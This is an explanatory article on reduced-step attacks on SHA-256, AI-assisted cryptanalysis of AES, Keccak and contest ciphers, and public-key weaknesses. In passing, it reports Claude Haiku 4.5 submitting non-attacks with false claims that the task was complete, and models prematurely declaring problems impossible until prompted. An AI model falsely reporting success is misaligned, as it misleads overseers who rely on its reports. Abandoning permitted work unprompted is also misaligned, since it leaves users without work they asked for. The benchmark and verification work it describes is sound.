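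The attacker leaves some early message words free and tries random first blocks until one produces a running value that the free words can connect to the solved part. In *The First Practical Collision for 31-Step SHA-256*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) stored about 900,000 partial solutions and matched first blocks against them. They found a collision in 1.2 hours on 64 threads. The two messages share their first 64 bytes and differ in five words of the second block. An earlier version of the attack was impractical because it needed a table of 2^48 entries.

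Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) made the next advance in *Pushing the Limit of Memory-efficient Collision Attack Framework for SHA-2* by putting differences into a different set of message words: W4 to W8, W12, W13, W20 and W22. These differences can cancel in every word from W23 to W34. But W35 includes σ0(W20), and no other term in that sum differs, so W35 must differ too. The attack therefore stops after 35 steps, for which the team found a real collision.

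Moving all nine differences one word later extends the attack by one step but requires far more computation, because more conditions fall in the later steps, where only repeated trials can meet them. In *Pushing Collision Attacks on SHA-2 to 39 Steps*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) use better paths of the same shape and estimate that an attack takes 2^58.1 computations for 36 steps and 2^104.3 for 38. The same method takes 2^79.1 for 37 steps and 2^168 for 39, the latter far more than brute force. The team has since produced an actual 36-step collision.

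Five months later, *Free State Words, Claws and Lists* (Porechna, Benisek and colleagues, 2026) reduced the 39-step figure by a factor of about 2^69. The attack uses the fact that at 39 steps the differences start so late that the first state words don't have to meet any conditions. Leaving four of these words free makes it possible to meet two 32-bit conditions largely by efficient search instead of by chance. For example, finding a solution to the condition on W16 takes about 2^11 evaluations of a simple function instead of 2^32 trials.

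Producing a message pair that meets every condition up to W17 now takes about as much work as 2^24.2 hash computations. The other 21 steps end in a collision with probability about 2^−74.5, so the whole attack takes about as much work as 2^98.7 hash computations and uses one mebibyte of memory. Hardware as fast as the Bitcoin network would need about 16 years.

Nobody has run this attack in full, and its cost depends mainly on the figure of 2^−74.5, estimated by sampling. Partial tests support the estimate. In one, 83 candidates met the condition on W17, compared with an expected 78.3. Gong and colleagues attacked the same path in the same month at an estimated cost of 2^108.8. The work of Porechna and colleagues began on HashSmash, a public board for attacks on reduced hash functions, where participants wrote their entries with AI coding agents.

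### Preimages on 20 and 47 steps

Finding a preimage for 16 steps of SHA-256 is easy if the attacker can ignore the padding. Each step uses a new message word, which the attacker can choose so that the state word *a* takes any value. The attacker can therefore pick the first eight words freely and use the other eight to set the state to its target. From step 17 on, the message schedule computes each word from earlier ones, so each step adds a 32-bit equation that the message has to satisfy.

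*Practical Preimages for 19- and 20-Step SHA-256 with Standard Padding* (Wain, 2026) solves four such equations together with the 72 bits that the padding of a 55-byte message fixes. Building on a technique by Basra, the attack sets the word e to all ones at two neighbouring steps. Ch then outputs f regardless of g, which splits the equations into two parts that are easier to solve. A 19-step preimage took a median of 19.5 seconds on one processor core, and a 20-step preimage takes about 191 hours on a ten-core Apple M4. One message found this way has a 20-step digest equal to the full SHA-256 digest of "abc".

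The 47-step preimage attack in *Dual-Syncopation Meet-in-the-Middle Attacks* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the meet-in-the-middle method, which also produced preimage attacks on MD5. According to Wain, it takes 2^255.6 computations. That is about a quarter fewer than the 2^256 needed for brute force, and just as infeasible. Preimage attacks reach more steps than collision attacks because they count as attacks if they take fewer than 2^256 computations, while a collision attack must take fewer than 2^128.

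| Attack | Steps | Cost | Method | Carried out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | 31 | 1.2 hours on 64 threads | Differential, two blocks | Yes, 2024 |
| Collision | 36 | About 2^58 | Differential, two blocks | Yes, 2026 |
| Collision | 39 | About 2^98.7, 1 MiB of memory | Differential, two blocks | No |
| Semi-free-start collision | 39 | Two minutes on 26 threads, once the path is known | Differential, one block | Yes, 2023 |
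| Preimage | 20 | 191 hours on one Apple M4 | Algebraic | Yes, 2026 |
| Preimage | 47 | 2^255.6 | Meet-in-the-middle | No |

### What automated search contributes

A cryptanalyst can write SHA-256 as a list of logical conditions and use a SAT solver to search for an input that produces a given output. This direct approach has worked only on heavily shortened versions of SHA-256. Oleg Zaikin used it to invert a 19-step version without padding, which took 18.5 hours on 192 processor cores.

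Solvers are much more useful for finding differential paths. In a path, each bit is either the same in both messages, changes from 0 to 1, or changes from 1 to 0. Two true-or-false variables record which case applies, and a list of constraints specifies the combinations that each addition, Ch and Maj allow. Changed bits add conditions to the path, so the researcher asks the solver for a path with as few of them as possible, first in the schedule words, then in the a words, then in the e words.

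Many paths that look promising are impossible because a condition in one step contradicts a condition in another. Researchers therefore add variables for the actual bit values in the crowded steps and have the solver find values and differences that are consistent. Wang's team built its SHA-1 path by hand, but doing this for SHA-256 is close to hopeless. In 2011 Florian Mendel, Tomislav Nad and Martin Schläffer reached 27 steps with a specialised search program, and described the task as "searching through a minefield of contradictions". The program was never made public, and open tools based on SAT solvers appeared more than ten years later.

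Until recently, researchers chose by hand which message-schedule words should differ. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Collision Attacks on SHA-256 up to 37 Steps with Improved Trail Search*, identified this as an obstacle to getting past 31 steps. They automated the choice, described the conditions from Ch and Maj more exactly, and published the first 37-step attack. For preimages, Guo and colleagues built a program that optimises a meet-in-the-middle attack within hours. Feng and Gao (2026), in *Conditional-Affine Redundant Clauses for SHA-256 Differential SAT*, improve the encoding by adding four logically redundant conditions for each bit of Ch and twelve for each bit of Maj, so that a solver can draw some conclusions sooner.

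### The records by year

The table shows how many steps the best attacks covered at the end of selected years.

| Year | Collision found | Best collision attack | Best preimage attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 18 | 18 | none |
| 2008 | 24 | 24 | none |
| 2009 | 24 | 24 | 43 |
| 2011 | 27 | 27 | 43 |
| 2013 | 28 | 31 | 45 |
| 2024 | 31 | 31 | 45 |
| 2026 (to December) | 36 | 39 | 47 |

Attacks on SHA-256 progress in jumps because a new idea often opens up several steps at once, after which each further step soon requires too much computation. In 2008 Indesteege, Mendel and colleagues, in *Collisions and other Non-Random Properties for Step-Reduced SHA-256*, found a 24-step collision with only 2^28.5 computations, but going beyond 24 steps took three years and a new search program. The largest jump came in 2009, when Sasaki, Wang and Aoki, in *Preimage Attacks on 41-Step SHA-256 and 46-Step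 SHA-512*, raised the preimage record from 24 steps to 41 by adapting the meet-in-the-middle method to SHA-256's message schedule.

Extrapolating from these numbers gives very different results depending on the period used. At the 2026 pace of eight steps a year, collision attacks would reach all 64 steps in about 2030. At the average pace since 2006, they would do so in about 2050, and at the pace from 2013 to 2025, they would never reach 64 steps.

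### What the security margin is worth

The security margin is the number of steps beyond the reach of the best known attack. SHA-256 has a margin of 25 steps against collisions, or 39% of its steps, and 17 steps against preimages. The margin depends on what counts as an attack. A 2012 attack finds inputs for 52 steps if the attacker may choose the starting value, and counting it would leave a margin of 12 steps.

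SHA-1 shows how quickly a security margin can disappear. In January 2005 Vincent Rijmen and Elisabeth Oswald published a collision attack on 53 of its 80 steps, which left 34% of the steps as a margin. In February Wang's team announced an attack on all 80.

SHA-256 looks harder than SHA-1 to break with a single advance, because attacks face more conditions per step. Wang's attack on SHA-1 had to satisfy only 70 conditions over 55 late steps, or about 1.3 per step. In the 39-step attack on SHA-256, the last 21 steps alone reduce the chance of success to 2^−74.5, equivalent to about 3.5 conditions per step.

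The current type of path also can't cover all 64 steps. The schedule rule works backwards as well as forwards, so any sixteen consecutive schedule words determine all the others, and two different messages can never agree on sixteen in a row. In a collision for the full function, differences must therefore appear somewhere in W16 to W31, again in W32 to W47, and again in W48 to W63. The attacker sets none of these words directly. A full attack would need a path that keeps producing and cancelling differences with little computation, and nobody has published one that comes close. Porechna and colleagues still say the full function has a "substantial security margin". But this argument covers only known kinds of path, and Wang's team broke SHA-1 by dropping restrictions that earlier researchers had accepted.

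### Are the margins too large?

In *Too Much Crypto*, a 2020 talk, Aumasson argued that many designs have more rounds than they need. Designers choose a high number as a precaution, and nobody lowers it after decades of attacks fail to break all the rounds. Later attacks often need less computation without breaking more rounds. Attacking seven rounds of the cipher AES took 2^155 operations in 2000 and 2^99 in 2013, and the improved attack that an AI found in 2026 also covers seven of the ten rounds. Aumasson adds that anyone who can perform 2^100 operations has easier ways into a system.

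The proposal would cut the cipher ChaCha from 20 rounds to 8, which would save time and energy. The same thinking influenced BLAKE3, a hash function that uses seven rounds instead of the ten in the version of BLAKE2 it builds on. According to *Too Much Crypto explained*, BLAKE3 is significantly faster than BLAKE2 or SHA-3, and projects such as LLVM and OpenZFS have adopted it. In July 2026, Aumasson was still confident that AI language models would not disprove the talk's conjectures.

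Aumasson did not propose a cut for SHA-256, but we can test the idea against its history. In 2020, the best collision attack covered 31 steps, and the longest collision actually found covered 28. If a designer had then reduced SHA-256 to 36 steps, five more than the best attack covered, the function would have lasted six years before researchers published a collision. A 39-step version would now have a theoretical attack of complexity 2^98.7, which still takes too much computation to carry out, so Aumasson could fairly count that version as a success.

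The case for keeping the margin is that reducing it would save little time and be hard to reverse. MD5 and SHA-1 stayed in use for years after researchers broke them, and a shortened SHA-256 would probably also stay in use after a break. Porechna and colleagues measured 11.85 nanoseconds for a 39-step computation on an Apple M1 Pro with its built-in SHA-256 instructions. At that rate, the remaining 25 of SHA-256's 64 steps add about an eighth of a second to hashing a one-gibibyte file.

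## What AI systems have found in ciphers and hash functions

AI systems have improved attacks on shortened versions of AES, SHA-3 and SHA-256, but nobody has published an AI attack on the full version of any of them. Most results extend methods that people invented, though some add a new idea. The strongest results are from the second half of 2026.

### Neural networks that recognise a cipher

In 2019 Aron Gohr trained a neural network to do one part of differential cryptanalysis on Speck32/64, a small cipher that encrypts 32 bits at a time in 22 rounds. Gohr encrypted pairs of plaintexts with a fixed difference under random keys for a few rounds, then trained the network to tell the resulting ciphertext pairs from random pairs. The network outperformed traditional differential tests on five to eight rounds, according to *A Quantization-Aware Training Based Lightweight Method for Neural Distinguishers*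 (2026).

To search for the key, an attacker can guess the last round's key, undo that round, and use such a network to score the result. A correct guess gives pairs that still look like Speck's output, while a wrong guess gives something closer to random data. Gohr used an eight-round network to attack 11 rounds. *Improved Differential-neural Cryptanalysis for Round-reduced Simeck32/64* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) also credits Gohr with a practical attack on 12 rounds.

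Adrien Benamira and colleagues explained in 2021 what the network had learned. According to *Improving Differential-Neural Distinguisher Model For DES, Chaskey, and PRESENT* (2022), the network approximates the cipher's difference distribution table, which records how often each input difference leads to each output difference. It also learns some information that the table leaves out. Other researchers have since trained networks for several more ciphers and combined them with other kinds of cryptanalysis.

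These networks can only learn patterns that appear in their training examples. Speck32/64 has such small blocks that a few rounds leave a detectable pattern. In the 39-step collision attack on SHA-256, by contrast, the last 21 steps succeed about once in 2^74.5 attempts, so no training set could contain even one success.

### A better attack on seven rounds of AES

AES is the most widely used symmetric cipher. With a 128-bit key, it scrambles a block of 16 bytes in ten rounds. Each round replaces every byte using a fixed table called the S-box, mixes the bytes together, and combines them with part of the key by XOR. In July 2026 Anthropic published an improved attack that its language model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found on a seven-round version. *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box*, by Nasr and Carlini, describes the attack and the earlier work it builds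 on.

That work began in 2008, when Hüseyin Demirci and Ali Aydın Selçuk observed a property of four rounds of AES that an attacker can use. If 256 inputs that differ only in their first byte go through four rounds, the first bytes of the outputs form a list of 256 bytes. There are 2^2048 possible lists of that length, but four rounds of AES can produce at most 2^200 of them, because 25 bytes of internal data determine the whole list.

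1. Compute every list that the four middle rounds can produce, and store them all in a table.
2. Have the victim encrypt a large number of chosen plaintexts.
3. Guess the key bytes needed to work through the outer rounds, which gives the list for the middle four. For seven rounds, this takes nine key bytes.
4. Look the list up in the table. The right guess always gives a list that is there, and a wrong guess almost never does.

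In this form the attack is slower than trying every 128-bit key. Orr Dunkelman, Nathan Keller and Adi Shamir made it faster in 2010 by noticing that one of the nine key bytes only changes the order of the list. They stored how often each value occurs instead of the order, so the attacker no longer had to guess that byte. They also shrank the table to 2^127 entries. In 2013, Derbez, Fouque and Jean reduced the work further, to 2^99 encryptions with 2^105 chosen plaintexts, in *Improved Key Recovery Attacks on Reduced-Round AES in the Single-Key Setting*.

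Mythos found a way to avoid guessing another key byte at the other end of the middle rounds. This byte is harder to remove because it changes the values in the list, whereas the other changes only their order. But the AES S-box has a simple algebraic form. It takes the reciprocal of a byte in a number system with 256 elements, then applies a fixed transformation that anyone can undo. The unknown key byte shifts all the values by the same amount before the attacker takes their reciprocals.

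Some quantities stay the same under shifts and reciprocals. The best known is the cross-ratio of four numbers a, b, c and d:

(a − c)(b − d) / ((a − d)(b − c))

The cross-ratio of 1, 2, 3 and 6 is 8/5. It stays 8/5 if you add 10 to each number or replace each number with its reciprocal. Mathematicians call combinations of these operations Möbius transformations, and Mythos called its idea a "Möbius bridge". The method computes a fingerprint of the list from ratios of sums of powers, in which the unknown byte cancels out, so the attacker can look up one fingerprint instead of trying 256 values for the byte.

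At first, computing the fingerprint took so much work that it cancelled the saving. Mythos then found shortcuts that cut the work per table entry from about 2^19 lookups to about 2^8.6. Nasr and Carlini estimate that the attack takes between 2^89.3 and 2^91.4 encryptions, depending on how they count operations. This is 194 to 832 times faster than the 2013 attack, a range Anthropic rounds to 200 to 800.

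The attack is still impractical, mainly because the victim has to encrypt 2^105 chosen plaintexts under one key. Hardware that encrypted blocks as fast as the Bitcoin network computes hashes would take about 1,300 years to do this. The attacker's computation would take between 9 and 38 days at the same rate, so Mythos sped up the part of the attack that already took less time. Against all ten rounds, the best published attacks are only about four times faster than trying every key.

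Human specialists had a very similar idea at about the same time. *The Cross-ratio Property and Its Use for Cryptanalysis of Round-reduced AES* (Bao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses the cross-ratio to reduce the time and memory needed for the same 2013 attack. The cryptographers' preprint archive received the paper on 29 July, one day after Anthropic's announcement, but the paper also contains two other techniques, so the specialists must have started well before then. Mythos had therefore matched good specialists on a problem that had seen no progress for 13 years, but it had not found something they couldn't.

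### How researchers prompted and supervised the model

People helped the search most by keeping the model from giving up. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reproduces the prompts. A researcher built software that let Mythos propose hypotheses and test them by experiment, then asked it to improve on the best attacks on AES. In the first runs, Mythos replied that AES was the most studied cipher and that "there's nothing easy to find".

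The researcher answered that models tend to think the problem is impossible and so don't try. Mythos then rewrote its own instructions to look for new ideas, and soon had some for six rounds. The researcher asked for seven. Over the next three days, Mythos received only three more prompts of any substance:

- to look for new attacks, as a top researcher would, instead of simple ones
- to stick with AES when it wanted to switch to another cipher
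- to ignore easy findings and aim for hard ones

None of these contained any cryptography. Mythos produced the main idea after three days and the finished attack a few days later. It wrote about a billion tokens (word fragments) in total, which cost roughly $100,000 at Anthropic's prices for using the model.

Anthropic also published a record of the run that produced the idea. Mythos edited this record for clarity, keeping every action but summarising the programs it ran and their output. The record is therefore better evidence of what the model tried than of exactly how it reasoned.

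Checking the attack took much longer than finding it. Nasr and Carlini, who are not cryptographers, spent several hundred hours over nearly a month learning enough to confirm the result and write the paper. *An improved attack on 7-round AES* (2026) describes Mythos as a tool they used, because Mythos did not choose to study AES or to publish.

### What Mythos did not find

Aumasson thinks the more significant result may be that Mythos found no stronger attack on AES, let alone one on all ten rounds. A long search by a capable model is a new kind of test, and AES did well in it. But shortly before the model found its attack, it had wrongly concluded that there was nothing to find. A failed AI search is weak evidence that a cipher is secure unless the search was thorough, and even this one took only about a week.

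Mythos did better against ciphers that people had studied less. The best published attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for small devices, needed 2^98 pairs of plaintexts. Mythos found one that needs fewer than 2^30 plaintexts and recovers the key in under an hour on a desktop computer. It also found a practical attack on 6 of the 32 rounds of the cipher Serpent. In the same project, it greatly weakened HAWK, a proposed public-key signature scheme.

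Anthropic reports improvements of less than a factor of ten in attacks on two hash functions, SHA-1 and Poseidon, a newer function with a more algebraic design. It reports no result for SHA-256 and does not say whether anyone tried to find one.

### A benchmark of 191 schemes

*CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on a much wider range of targets. Most of its 191 schemes are entries that lost in NIST's public competitions, including 50 hash functions from the contest that produced SHA-3. The benchmark does not include SHA-256 or SHA-3.

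Each model gets a scheme's source code and two hours to write a program that breaks it. A separate program holds any secret keys and answers only the queries that the rules allow. The attack counts as a success only if it works again on fresh secrets. In tests where a blind guess would be right half the time, the attack has to be right in at least 17 of 20 trials, which guessing would achieve about once in 800 attempts.

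Practical attacks were already known for 49 of the schemes. Only a few of the other 142 had a published one, so Fluri and colleagues also made weakened versions at three levels of difficulty. They aimed for about 2^30 to 2^40 operations to break an easy version and 2^60 to 2^80 to break a hard one. The table gives the share of targets that each model broke in at least one of two runs.

| Model | Known practical attack | Weakened, easy | Weakened, medium | Weakened, hard | Other schemes, full strength |
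|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 85.7% | 35.7% | 23.6% | 16.9% | 8.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.5% | 19.3% | 11.4% | 8.5% | 7.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75.5% | 17.1% | 8.6% | 7.7% | 6.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73.5% | 22.1% | 13.6% | 7.0% | 5.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 65.3% | 14.3% | 9.3% | 8.5% | 4.4% |

The last column overstates what the models achieved against the mathematics. Together, the models broke 14 schemes at full strength, but ten of those attacks exploited mistakes in the code the designers supplied, and two exploited a vague specification. Only two schemes had design flaws: KINDI, a public-key scheme whose published security proof contained an error, and SpoC, a symmetric cipher that also detects tampering.

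SpoC normally scrambles its starting state before it processes any data, but one version skips this step when there is nothing to process. An attacker can use one query for an empty message and another for a single block to learn the whole internal state after a single scrambling operation. That operation is reversible, so the attacker can run it backwards and recover the 128-bit key. Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 found this attack independently. Earlier published attacks had worked only on shortened versions or on a different variant, where the attack needed far more data.

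The models did not break any full-strength hash function through a design flaw unless a practical attack on it was already known. They found collisions in some that were already broken, such as Khichidi-1, whose running value shrinks to 32 bits. Mythos 5 also broke the hard versions of a few others, including Arirang and NaSHA. On weakened versions of Skein and MD6, it used a SAT solver, which did not finish in time.

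The models usually found the right weakness but ran out of time to exploit it. When Fluri and colleagues extended Mythos 5's time limit from two hours to sixteen, it broke 47 of the 49 schemes with known attacks, up from 42. For most of the additional schemes, it had already found the weakness within two hours. The extra time produced few more genuine breaks of full-strength designs, because most of the new successes there came from faulty code.

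Some of these successes may come from memorization, because most of the known attacks are in the public literature. To test for this, Fluri and colleagues included AIMer, a signature scheme whose best known attack appeared in May 2026, after the models' training data ended. The published attack works when the attacker sees the same secret used with 11 different public values. None of the six models rediscovered its method. Four found a simpler attack, but even the best version needed about 24 public values.

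These scores date from July 2026, and stronger models have come out since. They also leave out GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, which Fluri and colleagues couldn't test because the models' safeguards blocked the work.

### Collisions on shortened SHA-3

AI systems have since set a record on a shortened version of Keccak, the function behind SHA-3. Full SHA-3 has 24 rounds and a 1,600-bit state. Keccak's designers run a public contest with smaller versions, and one challenge, open since 2011, was to find a collision for six rounds with an 800-bit state and a 160-bit digest. Brute force would take about 2^80 computations. *Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, November 2026) reported that a team of AI agents had found a method needing about 2^49.5, and included the colliding messages. Xiaoyun Wang, who led the attacks on MD5 and SHA-1, co-wrote the paper.

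The attack uses a symmetry in which every 32-bit word of Keccak's state consists of two identical halves. Each round adds a constant that disturbs this pattern, but Keccak's other operations preserve it. Earlier attacks of this kind started from symmetric messages, and the constants destroyed the pattern within three rounds. The agents tried the same approach, found only an attack that would require 2^79.6 computations, and concluded that the problem was impossible.

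A researcher then told them, falsely, "Someone has already done six rounds." This led the model to check whether the symmetry had to be there from the start. It built messages that begin without the pattern but whose irregularities cancel the constants, making the state symmetric after three rounds. The part of the state that determines the digest can then take only 2^101 values before the last nonlinear operation, instead of 2^160. A birthday search among these values takes about 2^50.8 attempts, each requiring about two-fifths of the work of a full six-round computation.

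The same project produced 12 other results, including a collision for a compression function built from seven-round AES. An attacker who can choose the starting value can find such a collision on a laptop. Model use for all 13 results cost less than $1,000, not counting the computer clusters that ran the heaviest attacks. Liu and colleagues stress that the results do not affect the full versions of SHA-3 and AES, and that the agents worked within known families of attack and did not invent a new one.

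The best example of AI assistance with SHA-256 is the collision attack by Porechna and colleagues, which greatly reduced the work needed for 39 steps but did not extend to a 40th step.

### How to check a claimed break

Anyone can check a collision by hashing the two messages and comparing the digests. The check works no matter who found the collision or whether the reasoning behind the attack was sound. Liu and colleagues published 25 examples, and a short program can verify all of them in less than a tenth of a second.

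Nobody can check the AES attack this way, because nobody can carry out 2^89 encryptions. Nasr and Carlini tested its parts instead:

1. They proved that the right key always gives a matching fingerprint, so the attack can't miss it.
2. They proved that wrong keys rarely match, had the proof checker Lean verify this, and confirmed it by trying every case on small examples.
3. They ran the complete attack on a miniature AES with a 24-bit key, where it is slower than brute force but shows that the parts work together.
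4. They timed the main operations of the old and new attacks on a real computer, to confirm that the saving was more than an effect of how they counted.

A Lean proof guarantees only the statement it proves, so people still have to confirm that the statement covers what the attack needs. Liu and colleagues avoid most of this work by having their agents aim for attacks they can run. They found that models that reason about an attack without running it often miscount the attacker's degrees of freedom or leave out some of the resources the attack needs.

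Human proofs contain errors too. Aumasson had language models check the security proofs in papers from EUROCRYPT 2026, a leading cryptography conference, and they found problems in most of them, although a flawed proof can still have a true conclusion.

A model's report of success can also be false. In the tests by Fluri and colleagues, the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 often submitted something that wasn't an attack, such as an all-zero key, along with a message that the task was complete. The automatic check rejected these submissions at once, but someone who read only the model's report might have believed it.

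### A claim to have broken 92% of SHA-256

In March 2026 a researcher working with Claude announced that they had broken 92% of SHA-256 across all 64 steps. The researcher advised organisations to start evaluating a move to other hash functions, but acknowledged in the same report that they had not found a collision for the full function. After questions on a web forum, the researcher revised the report to make this clearer, describing the result as 92% of the way to a single collision.

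A percentage like this is a poor measure of how much work remains. Going from 36 to 39 steps covers less than 5% more of SHA-256, but the best collision attacks need about 2^58 computations for 36 steps and 2^98.7 for 39, more than a trillion times as many. A real break would have been easy to demonstrate by publishing two short messages with the same hash, which anyone could check.

False claims spread more widely in November 2026, when social media posts said that an AI had broken RSA, a common public-key system. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) traces the rumours to a result that did not concern RSA. Anthropic then published four papers on the mathematics behind newer public-key standards. One describes improved attacks for future quantum computers, and the other three support the standards' security. By then, *Cryptographers Form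 Review Group Amid AI Encryption Rumors* (Brooks, 2026) reports, 21 cryptographers had formed a group to review claimed breaks.

On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithm and published no method, so the public can't check the findings. They said that the weaknesses don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers. One of these standards, the signature scheme SLH-DSA, is built from a hash function, which can be SHA-256. A practical way to find SHA-256 preimages would affect SLH-DSA, so if the companies are right, the weaknesses they announced don't include one.

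## Why public-key encryption is more exposed than hashing

The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced on 5 December 2026 are almost certainly in public-key cryptography. A public-key method must use a mathematical problem with enough structure to let the owner of the private key quickly recover the input from the output, and an attacker can study the same structure. Nobody needs to reverse a hash function, so its designers can try to avoid any patterns an attacker could exploit.

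### The hidden way back

Cryptographers call the hidden way to reverse the calculation a trapdoor. In RSA, which Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman invented in 1977, the trapdoor is a pair of prime numbers. A toy version works as follows.

1. The owner picks two secret primes, 5 and 11, and publishes their product, 55, together with the number 3.
2. To send the message 7, anyone can compute 7³ = 343 and divide by 55. The remainder, 13, is the encrypted message.
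3. The owner subtracts 1 from each prime and multiplies the results, 4 × 10 = 40. The private key is a number that leaves a remainder of 1 when multiplied by 3 and divided by 40. Here it is 27, because 3 × 27 = 81.
4. The owner raises 13 to the 27th power and divides by 55. The remainder is 7, the original message.

Anyone who can split 55 into 5 × 11 can carry out step 3 as easily as the owner. Breaking RSA is therefore no harder than factoring the public number.

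According to *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, designers of symmetric ciphers can add layers of scrambling that are easy to apply and hard to undo. Public-key designers can't work this way because they need a trapdoor, a secret shortcut that lets the private key's owner reverse the encryption. According to the post, people have found only a handful of problems with a usable trapdoor, and too few researchers have studied even the older ones to be sure that no good attacks remain.

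Hash functions alone are a poor substitute for a trapdoor. Ralph Merkle thought of a way to use them as one in the 1970s. In one version, two people publicly agree on a list of n² possible inputs. Each picks n of them at random, hashes them, and publishes the digests. By the birthday calculation, they have probably picked at least one input in common, and the matching digest shows them both which one it is. That input is their shared secret. An eavesdropper sees only digests and has to hash about n² inputs to find it.

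In 2009 Boaz Barak and Mohammad Mahmoody proved that if users compute n hashes each, no scheme based only on an ideal hash function can force an eavesdropper to do much more than n² work. If each user computed 2^40 hashes and sent the other 35 terabytes of digests, the eavesdropper would need 2^80 hashes, which hardware as fast as the Bitcoin network could compute in about 20 minutes. Every known way to give the users a much larger advantage relies on a structured problem. If no such problem is hard, we live in the world Impagliazzo called Minicrypt, where secure public-key encryption is impossible even though hashing can be secure.

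### How structure helps an attacker factor numbers

The obvious way to factor a number is trial division, which means dividing it by one prime after another. For a 2,048-bit RSA key made from two 1,024-bit primes, that takes about 2^1,014 divisions. The best known method for ordinary computers takes about 2^117 steps.

Much of the saving comes from a fact about squares. If two squares leave the same remainder when divided by n, their difference is a multiple of n, and it also splits into two factors, since x² − y² = (x − y)(x + y). Those factors often divide the primes of n between them. For example, take n = 1,817:

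- 43² leaves the remainder 32, which is 2⁵.
- 47² leaves the remainder 392, which is 2³ × 7².

Neither remainder is a square, but their product is 2⁸ × 7² = 112². So (43 × 47)² leaves the same remainder as 112². Since 43 × 47 leaves the remainder 204, (204 − 112) × (204 + 112) = 92 × 316 is a multiple of 1,817. Euclid's method for finding common factors gives 23 as a factor of both 92 and 1,817, so 1,817 = 23 × 79.

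The work lies in finding enough remainders that have only small prime factors, so that some of them multiply to a square. A sieve searches for them in bulk. The number field sieve looks for them partly in a larger number system, where the numbers it has to split are much smaller and so more often have only small factors. Its number of steps grows roughly as

exp(1.923 × (ln n)^(1/3) × (ln ln n)^(2/3))

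where exp is the exponential function and ln the natural logarithm. The table applies this formula and those for earlier methods to a 2,048-bit key. The formulas leave out some smaller factors, so the results are approximate.

| Method | Introduced | Steps for a 2,048-bit key |
|---|---|---|
| Trial division | Antiquity | 2^1,014 |
| Pollard's rho method | 1975 | 2^512 |
| Quadratic sieve | 1981 | 2^146 |
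| Number field sieve | About 1990 | 2^117 |

Three ideas in about fifteen years cut the exponent in the running time of factoring by almost nine-tenths. In 1977 Rivest estimated that factoring a 129-digit RSA number would take 40 quadrillion years. Volunteers with about 1,600 computers factored it in eight months in 1993 and 1994, using the quadratic sieve.

RSA users have responded with longer keys, but each additional bit adds little security. Doubling an RSA key from 1,024 to 2,048 bits multiplies the work of the number field sieve by about 2^30, while doubling an AES key from 128 to 256 bits multiplies the work of brute force by 2^128. Regenscheid (2026), of NIST, rates RSA with 3,072-bit keys at 128 bits of security against ordinary computers. That public key takes up 384 bytes, compared with 16 for an AES key of the same strength.

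Until 2026, the factoring record was RSA-250, an 829-bit number from a public list of challenges, which took a research team about 2,700 years of processor-core time in 2020. The 862-bit RSA-260 was factored in 2026, and the 896-bit RSA-896 was factored 16 days later with the help of Claude. By the formula above, RSA-896 takes about seven times as much work as RSA-250. More hardware or better-tuned software can account for a step of that size, so the record alone is not evidence of a better method. A 2,048-bit key would take about 35 billion times as much work as RSA-896.

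### Elliptic curves

Most websites now use elliptic-curve cryptography, which needs much shorter keys. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions, called points, to a certain kind of equation, together with a rule for adding two points to get a third. Everyone knows a starting point G. The key's owner picks a secret number d, adds together d copies of G, and publishes the result. Repeated doubling makes this quick even when d has 256 bits, but finding d from the result seems to be hard.

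Neal Koblitz and Victor Miller independently proposed elliptic-curve cryptography in 1985. Nobody has published an equivalent of the number field sieve for the curves in common use. The best published attack on a well-chosen curve resembles a birthday search for a hash collision, so a 256-bit curve takes about 2^128 steps to break. Regenscheid rates P-256, NIST's standard curve of that size, at 128 bits of security, the same as 3,072-bit RSA.

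Breaking P-256 and finding a SHA-256 collision therefore have the same nominal difficulty, about 2^128 operations. But a collision can be found in about that many operations even for an ideal hash function with a 256-bit output, whereas the estimate for P-256 assumes that nobody finds a faster attack using the arithmetic of the curve.

### What Shor's algorithm exploits

In 1994 Peter Shor found a quantum algorithm that would break both RSA and elliptic curves. It exploits a repeating pattern. If you multiply 12 by itself again and again and keep only the remainder after division by 55, you get 12, 34, 23, 1, and then the same four numbers forever. The pattern has a period of 4, and the number halfway through it, 34, has a square that leaves the remainder 1. So 34² − 1 = 33 × 35 is a multiple of 55. The first factor shares 11 with 55, and the second shares 5. (If the period is odd or the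 factors turn out to be useless, the attacker starts again with a number other than 12.)

For a real key, the period is too long for an ordinary computer to find in practice. A quantum computer can prepare a superposition of a huge number of exponents and compute all the corresponding powers at once. It then applies the quantum Fourier transform, which cancels the amplitudes of most outcomes and leaves those that match the period. Measuring the result gives a number from which an ordinary computer can work out the period.

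The number of basic operations grows roughly as the cube of the key length, to about nine billion for 2,048 bits, so longer keys hardly help. Elliptic curves have a similar repeating pattern, because repeatedly adding a point to itself eventually leads back to the starting point.

Nobody has found a repeating pattern in SHA-256 that would let an attacker recover inputs. Grover's algorithm works on SHA-256, but it needs about 2^128 sequential evaluations to find a preimage.

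NIST has therefore standardised replacements based on other problems. Its two main post-quantum standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on a secret key and ML-DSA for signatures, use lattices, which are regular grids of points, here in hundreds of dimensions. In the simplest designs, the private key describes the grid by short steps that are nearly at right angles, and the public key describes the same grid by long, skewed steps. The short steps make it easy to find the grid point nearest to a given position, but finding it with only the long steps takes an enormous search.

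Most practical schemes use structured lattices, in which one row of numbers generates many others. This structure makes keys much smaller, but it might also help an attacker. The public key of ML-KEM-768 takes 1,184 bytes, while that of FrodoKEM-976, a scheme of similar strength without the extra structure, takes 15,632.

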